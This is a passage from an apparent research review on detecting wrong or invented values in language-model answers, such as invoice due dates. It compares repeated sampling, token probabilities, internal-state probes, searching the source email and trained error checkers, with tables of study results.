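The full GPT-4.1 had the worst result. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. A program that accepted any answer with at least 80% agreement would therefore have been right only about half the time. GPT-4.1 mini did better when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

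Agreement was more informative in mathematics, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, than in science, with 0.20 to 0.38. Ding's analysis of the errors suggests why. Wrong answers in mathematics often scattered over many numbers. In science, the same wrong option kept coming back, and on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. (Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys.)

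Part of the agreement on science questions came from the position of the options. Ding reordered the options for 48 questions and checked whether the model still chose the same answer, whatever its letter. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. A bias toward certain letters could also explain some of Gemma's 77 repeated errors, because Hariprasad changed the wording around the options but kept their order.

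Asking a different model is not an independent check either. In a small follow-up on 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Ding estimates that they would have matched on about 5 by chance. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less clear for Claude Opus 4.7.

The study let participants write their own prompts and didn't record which model versions they used. Ding reran part of the comparison with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than mini's but no more accurate. The study also tested commercial models, so its percentages don't carry over to a 3-billion-parameter model on a phone.

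Software can ask each question far fewer times if it stops once the answers have clearly settled. In a simulation on the collected answers, a rule of this kind needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Do small models err more erratically?

If small models' errors scatter more than large models' errors, repeating a question should detect errors better in small models. The best evidence comes from IBM, where Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times for *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers were the same. The questions in the table come from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question.

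An answer is "flagged" if it was not consistent. The paper reports how many questions fell into each group, and the shares of wrong and right answers flagged are calculated from those counts. The last column gives the accuracy of the consistent answers.

| Model | Temperature | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 39% | 11% | 73% |
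| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 81% | 33% | 86% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 1.0 | 81% | 51% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.0 | 6% | 1% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 20% | 3% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.0 | 41% | 7% | 88% |

At a temperature of 1.0, asking the same question repeatedly flagged about four-fifths of the small models' wrong answers, compared with 6% to 41% of the larger models'. In this test, the small models' answers varied more than the larger models' both when they were wrong and when they were right, so the method also flagged a third of Llama 3 8B's correct answers and half of DeepSeek's.

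We can combine the two effects by treating the flag as a signal with only two values. Its AUROC is then the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers not flagged. That gives 0.74 for Llama 3 8B, which is close to the audit's figure for trivia, and 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 72B gets 0.67 and DeepSeek 7B gets 0.65.

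With inconsistent answers removed, Llama 3 8B is about as accurate as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, at 86% and 83% respectively. But this leaves the smaller model with answers to only half of the questions, compared with 94% for the larger one, and that half probably contains a larger share of easy questions.

Temperature matters as much as the choice of model. Comparing repeated answers caught fewer than half as many of Llama 3 8B's errors at 0.3 as at 1.0, and the model's average accuracy was only 3 points higher at 0.3. A developer who plans to compare repeated answers should therefore avoid a very low temperature, even if a low one is better for single answers.

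Even at a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3 8B's total score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the ten runs, although it answered half of the questions inconsistently.

Other evidence on model size is mixed. In Ding's study, average agreement on the science questions rose from 76% for GPT-4.1 nano to 89% for the full model, which fits IBM's pattern. On the mathematics questions, mini's answers agreed with each other at least as much as the full model's did. The smallest model was the most consistent in Hariprasad's test, although that test used reworded questions at temperature zero. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found about the same level of certainty in wrong answers from Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

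In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested rewording on a wider range of 13 models, including Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models several versions of questions about facts and mathematics. A language model wrote the new versions, and two automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set, had exactly the same meaning. The models generated every answer from the most probable tokens, so random sampling did not affect the results.

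Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of a model's questions, the original answer's grade differed from the most common grade across the versions. Up to 47% of the sets of versions contained conflicting results. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority vote was about 2 points below its original score, even though the grade changed on 22% of the questions.

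The study's accuracy figures don't show that small models are more sensitive to wording. On school arithmetic, rewording lowered Qwen3's accuracy by an average of 4.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 6.3 at 8 billion and 5.4 at 32 billion. But the study also shows that individual answers can change much more than such averages suggest.

The grading also limits what the factual questions can show about fabrication. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change from one wrong answer to another would not affect the grade. Qwen3 0.6B got none of the short factual questions right in any version, so its results could look stable even if its answers changed every time.

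### Which wrong due dates would repetition catch?

Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict between these results. Repetition worked best when the model had to guess among many possible answers, as with false premises, trivia and competition mathematics. It worked worst when the model had to choose from a short list and something in the question repeatedly led it to the same wrong option. IBM's test shows that errors can still vary with only four options if the model is small and the temperature is high.

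The kind of error also matters. The audit and *HACK* both used TriviaQA, but the audit counted every wrong answer, most of which probably came from ignorance. *HACK* excluded errors from ignorance and kept those caused by a change of prompt. The audit's cut-off was also strict enough to withhold nearly half of the right answers, so it would have caught some errors that *HACK*'s more balanced cut-off missed.

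None of these studies tested dates or amounts that a model should take from a document. In the arithmetic problems, the model has to calculate the answer from the numbers supplied. The questions about medical abstracts supply the evidence, but the answer is one of three words.

We can therefore only guess how well repetition would work for invoices, and the result depends on why the date is wrong. If the model answers without searching the mailbox, it could produce any of hundreds of dates, as with a birthday. Its wrong answers should vary between attempts, so repetition should catch most of them, unless the model keeps producing a common default date.

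Suppose an email gives a date of issue and a delivery date but no due date. A model that doesn't abstain when asked for the due date has two obvious candidates, and it may pick the same one every time.

Existing tests could settle much of this with little work. Comparing the invented values across Roig's repeated runs would show how often a model invents the same rent or deposit twice. Including the questions whose answers are in the documents would also show how many correct values the same check would withhold.

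## Detectors that use probabilities, internal states or the source

A developer can also check for a wrong due date without asking the question again. Software can record the probability of each token or read the model's internal state while the model writes, or it can search the email for the date afterwards. The choice depends on what the developer can access. Apple's on-device model doesn't reveal its token probabilities to app developers, and only someone who runs a model from its downloaded parameters can read its internal states. Searching the email requires only the email and the model's answer.

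### Token probabilities

The usual way to turn token probabilities into one score for a whole answer is to take their geometric mean,

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of tokens. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is 1 divided by this mean.

Suppose a model writes the wrong due date in ten tokens: "The", "invoice", "is", "due", "on", a space, "1", "2", "March" and a period. It gives the wrong digit, "2", a probability of 0.20 and each of the other tokens 0.99. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is still 0.84 because the other nine are so high.

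For another invoice, the model writes the right date, 14 March, and gives each token of the date a probability of 0.99. Two tokens outside the date have a probability of only 0.40, because the model could easily have begun with "Your" or written "payable" instead.

| Score | "12 March" (wrong) | "14 March" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten tokens | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Lowest of all ten tokens | 0.20 | 0.40 |
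| Mean of the three date tokens | 0.58 | 0.99 |

Averaging over the whole sentence ranks the wrong answer slightly above the right one. Using only the lowest token probability ranks them correctly, but it would also flag a right answer that contained one unusual word. Scoring only the date avoids both problems.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) compared scores of this kind. In one of its tests, the AUROC was 0.556 for a score based on the mean, 0.691 for one based on the lowest token, and 0.793 for one based on the least probable run of neighboring tokens. The lowest-token score beat the mean in seven of eight comparisons.

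One token may be enough for short answers. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used only the first token of the answer that carries content. They took the 100 most probable candidates for that token, computed the entropy *H* of their probabilities, and defined confidence as

1 − *H*/ln 100

This value is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For a digit with the probabilities from the invoice example at temperature 1.0 (64%, 20%, 14% and 2%), it would be 0.79.

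Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions, without documents or tools. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement with ten sampled answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its lead over agreement was statistically clear in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so they describe the two as matched. But first-token confidence needs only one answer, instead of the eleven needed to measure agreement. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and a higher temperature might have made agreement a better detector, as it did in IBM's test.

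Their method would have to be changed to check dates in models that write one digit at a time, because the "1" in "12 March" may be almost certain even when the "2" is a guess.

These signals may be weaker in very small models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B when it answered without reasoning. On one set of questions, four scores based on token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.63. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that no score of this kind can detect a wrong date if the model gives it a high probability.

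If software blocks "N/A" as an answer on a form, a detector that records the probabilities after the blocking would report a confident answer even if the model had favored leaving the date out. *Native Association* (2026), which describes a model that reads players' shirt numbers from images, avoids this by feeding the finished answer back through the model without the blocking. The extra pass takes about 10% as long as writing the answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* used the same kind of pass to recover probabilities for answers that models had written years earlier, so a company could also use it on its own stored answers.

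The most relevant test on real invoices, Kumar's *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), used a large model, GPT-4o. The model extracted fields such as dates, addresses and tax numbers from invoices it was given, so these were not tool-free answers. It got about 27% of the fields wrong. The average log-probability of the value's own tokens detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.744 for agreement among five samples. Scoring only the value therefore doesn't guarantee a good detector. Kumar attributes many of the errors to poor scans, and says a model can copy a misread character with high probability.

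Kumar got a much better result, 0.880, by training a classifier on the lowest values, spread and entropy of the probabilities as well as their average. Some of that gain came from the classifier's other inputs, which were the type of each field and the probabilities from a second reading of the invoice.

### Internal states

Ferrando and colleagues found one direction inside a small model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. A linear probe is a more systematic way to find such a direction. Researchers build one in four steps:

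1. They collect many answers from a model and label each token as part of a correct or an invented detail.
2. They run the answers through the model and record the list of numbers that represents each token at one layer.
3. A training algorithm finds a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for invented details and low for correct ones.
4. For a new answer, software computes the weighted sum at every token and converts it to a probability.

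The formula is

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of numbers, **w** holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ turns any number into a probability. A real list has thousands of numbers. If it had only two, 0.5 and −1, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. They asked models without tools for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each detail.

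Their training method also allows for errors confined to a few digits. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so the probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. The later part of training therefore requires only one token in an invented detail to score high, while every token in a correct detail has to score low.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy needs several answers to the same question, while the other signals need only one. For the last row, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model.

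| Signal | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The probes are clearly better on long answers. But a due date is more like a trivia answer, and on trivia the plain linear probe did slightly worse than token entropy, which needs no training. Only the probe with adapters beat token entropy, and that probe requires a developer who can modify the model.

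Even on long answers, the linear probe caught only 59% of the invented details at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. When the researchers used probes to make models abstain, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Errors in the labels also limit how well any probe can score. In a test of the labeling, Claude found 81% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged.

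The mathematics column shows how well the probes transfer, because the researchers trained them on factual answers, not on mathematics. Probes trained only on long answers did nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, but probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

Simhi and colleagues studied errors about facts that a model knows. They trained probes on errors caused by one type of prompt and tested them on errors caused by another. Performance dropped by less than 5%, even though different prompts made the models fail on different questions. This suggests that such errors share an internal sign, which is encouraging because comparing repeated answers often fails to expose them.

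Obeso and colleagues also had one model read another's answers, and the reading model's probe usually detected inventions almost as well as it did in that model's own answers. A probe that works on another model's text can't depend on the writing model's uncertainty, so it probably depends on whether the reading model recognizes the fact. No model can recognize the due date on a private invoice, so a probe trained on public facts may do much worse on invoices. Obeso and colleagues did not test this, and their method doesn't explicitly target answers that contradict a supplied document.

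A probe for dates would also have to read the right tokens. *LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first locates the tokens that matter most to the fact, then examines their internal states. For an invoice, ordinary software could locate the date's tokens, because it can recognize a date.

### Looking for the value in the email

A program that has the source document can check an answer without using the model's probabilities. It extracts the date or amount from the answer, converts it to a standard format and searches the document for it. The app that exposed the invented snippet titles similarly checked them against a list of real titles.

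Suppose the supplier's email gives an issue date of 12 March 2026, charges of 1,000.00 for goods and 240.00 for delivery, and a due date written as "14/03/2026". The table shows how a plain text search would treat several answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Search result |
|---|---|---|
| Due on 15 March | No | Not found, so flagged |
| Due on 12 March | No | Found as the issue date, so accepted |
| Due on 14 March | Yes | Not found in that format, so flagged |
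| Total of 1,240.00 | Yes | Not found, because it is a sum, so flagged |
| Total of 1,000.00 | No | Found as the charge for goods, so accepted |

Converting dates to a standard format fixes the third row, although "03/04/2026" could still mean 3 April or 4 March. The total is harder, because the program would need to know which numbers to add. Dates can require arithmetic too. If the email said "payment within 30 days of issue", the right answer would be 11 April, which does not appear in the text.

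The most dangerous rows are those where the search accepts a real value from the wrong field. These errors are also likely to be common, because a model that misreads an email usually returns a value that appears in it, just as the home-automation models usually picked a real device.

A stricter program could make the model copy the line that contains the due date, then check that the line is in the email, contains the date and mentions payment. "Issued on 12 March" would fail the last check. A correct date under an unusual heading would fail it too, and somebody would have to look at such cases by hand.

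Kumar's full detector combines a search like this with other signals. GPT-4o reads each invoice twice. In one reading, it must fill in every field on a list, which encourages it to invent missing values. In the other, it lists the values it finds in the document. If the first reading gives "12 March" as a due date and the second gives none, the disagreement is a sign that the date may be invented. The detector also uses the token probabilities, the quality of the scan and the position of each value on the page. Its AUROC was 0.928 on 267 fields, and 0.911 without the second reading.

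The two most influential of its 40 features measure how closely the text in the relevant part of the invoice matches the extracted value. By the paper's definitions, they are closer to an approximate search for the value than to measures of how readable the scan was, which is how Kumar presents them. This makes them decent evidence for value matching.

Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, reports an impossible accuracy of 99.1% for the 80% of fields with the highest scores. Only about 73% of all the fields were correct, so even a perfect detector that accepted 80% of them could not be more than 92% accurate. The AUROC may still be right, but the 99.1% is not a sound basis for planning a payments system.

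### Checkers trained on inserted errors

Another option is to train a second model to compare an answer with its source. It could catch a value taken from the wrong field, because it can learn what the words around a number mean. Training requires many wrong answers with the errors marked. Natural errors are slow to find and label, so researchers often create errors themselves.

Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, took correct answers about financial reports from two question sets, FinQA and TAT-QA, and inserted six types of error, recording each change. In one answer about a company's bonds, "due September 2018" became "due August 2008". They then trained four models on up to 36,000 examples to find and correct the errors when given the source text.

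The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect score is 100. Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 4B have about 4 billion parameters, and Phi-4 has about 14 billion. The two OpenAI models had no special training.

| Checker | Wrong numbers | Wrong dates | Any error present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24 | 25 | 78 |
| o3 | 52 | 84 | 90 |
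| Phi-4-mini, trained | 51 | 66 | 88 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 48 | 59 | 90 |
| Phi-4, trained | 86 | 93 | 98 |

The scores in the last column make all of them look better than they are. About two-thirds of the training examples contained an error, and if the test set had the same mix, a program that flagged every answer would score 81. The small checkers' scores of 88 and 90 would then be only a modest improvement on flagging everything, and the checkers did much worse at finding which number or date was wrong. Training on 36,000 examples instead of 8,000 raised Phi-4-mini's score on numbers from 29 to 51.

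Tan and colleagues work for Pegasi AI and tested the checkers only on inserted errors. Whether those resemble natural errors matters a great deal for dates. If the inserted date "August 2008" appears nowhere else in the financial report, a text search would catch it. A model that misreads a report is more likely to give another date from the same page. A checker could be good at catching the first kind of error but not the second.

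There is some evidence that training on induced errors carries over to errors that models make on their own. *Osiris* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter checker trained this way and tested on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors models had made when answering from documents. The checker found a larger share of these errors than GPT-4o did. But a checker can find more errors by flagging more text, and the paper describes its precision and accuracy only as "competitive".

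In *Better Together*, Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues (2025) tested Osiris and four other small open models on locating false statements without a source, so the models had to rely on memory. Each of the 1,000 test sentences joined two claims, either of which could be false. With one prompt, Ministral caught 99% of the false claims, but only 53% of the claims it flagged were false, which is close to the percentage it would have got by flagging every claim.

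Asking the models to rewrite the sentence correctly worked better than asking them to mark the errors. The best method, a vote across three prompts, judged 75% of claims correctly. The researchers also wrote 100 harder sentences by hand, such as "The Eagles broke up in 1976, the same year that Mao Zedong died." (The band broke up in 1980.) The best model handled both claims correctly in only 48 of them. Its corrections weren't necessarily right, because the scoring accepted any change that removed the false claim. For example, one model received full marks for changing Led Zeppelin's place of origin from Alaska to Birmingham, although the band formed in London.

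These false claims are also inserted, but the larger problem for invoices is that the checkers had no source to check against. A second small model may have learned in training when a famous band broke up, but it won't have learned a supplier's due date.

Human labels would allow a fairer test of checkers that do have the source. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues had people mark content that the source does not support in over 1,000 examples.

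### Checking an answer against a tool's result

If a model searches the mailbox, the search result becomes the source for checking its answer. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 48,741 conversations for training and testing checkers on answers based on tool results. Some of the answers are correct. In others, the model contradicts the tool's result, adds unsupported details, leaves out something the user needed or claims an ability that none of its tools provides.

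The researchers created most of the contradictions by changing the tool's result and leaving the answer alone. For example, a tool converts a color to the values 184, 147 and 115, and the answer repeats them correctly. They then replace the values in the tool's result with 95, 72 and 54, which makes the answer wrong. This method is quick and shows exactly where the error is, but the new values are unrelated to the old ones, whereas a real misreading might confuse two similar fields.

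The dataset also includes 9,163 natural answers to requests for which the tool had already returned a result. They come from four open models, three of which have 4 billion parameters or fewer. Other language models judged that 2,155 of the answers contained an error. About 14% of these errors were contradictions, which is only some 300 answers, or 3% of the total. The true figure may be higher, because GPT-4o reviewed only a sample of cases where the two main judges disagreed. Still, the low rate fits Shahriar and Mastoi's finding that small models usually copy a value correctly when they have it.

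The table gives F1 scores for detecting contradictions. "Flagged" means the checker detected the error somewhere in the answer, and "located" means it marked the incorrect words. PsiloQA, the dataset from *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), contains answers in 14 languages with the errors marked.

| Checker | Flagged | Located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 55 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on PsiloQA | 47 | 41 |
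| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on RAGTruth | 71 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on ToolHACE | 93 | 72 |

A 2-billion-parameter checker trained on the dataset easily beat GPT-4o, while the same model trained on other datasets located far fewer of the errors. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that checkers need training on tool-based conversations. They may be right, but the checker could also have learned to recognize traces of the method that created the errors. The researchers found two such traces. In an early version, 99% of the answers that claimed an ability the assistant lacked ended with "Would you like...", and a checker could identify two other kinds of error from the answer's length. The researchers removed both traces, but others may remain.

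They also argue that the inserted errors resemble natural ones because the mix of types is similar. Contradictions, for example, made up 11% of the inserted errors and 14% of the natural ones. But the researchers chose how many errors of each type to insert, so a similar mix doesn't show that an inserted contradiction looks like a natural one. Training a checker only on inserted errors and testing it only on natural ones would be more convincing, but the main results combine both kinds.

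### When no tool ran

Every conversation in ToolHACE includes a tool result, and the instructions for the language models tested as checkers state this. The dataset therefore contains no cases like the invented snippet titles, which the model usually wrote without searching. Even the answers that claim an ability the model lacks follow a successful call to another tool.

Other detector research often studies answers given without tools, such as Gabriel and Wang's trivia answers and Obeso and colleagues' long answers. But those questions are about public facts, so researchers can label the answers with an answer key or a web search. To label an invented due date, they would need access to the mailbox that the model failed to search.

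In Ivanov and colleagues' survey of existing datasets, the tool-use benchmarks judge whether the model made the right call but don't mark errors in the final answer, and the datasets that do mark errors contain no tool calls. The traces that Soni and Gurram collected, which include many answers written after the model skipped a tool call, may be the closest thing to a suitable test set. No published study seems to have tested token probabilities or probes on them.

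Value matching and checkers that compare an answer with a document both need a source. Without one, the model's own signals might still work. If the model is guessing among many dates, the tokens of the date should have low probabilities, although a common default such as "30 days" could still have a high probability.

Looking up the date is usually better than relying on the probability the model gave it. If the log shows that the model didn't search the mailbox, the program can run the search, then either give the model the email and ask again or compare the first answer with the email. If the phone is offline and can't reach the mailbox, the safest choice is to withhold the date, even if the model gave it a high probability.
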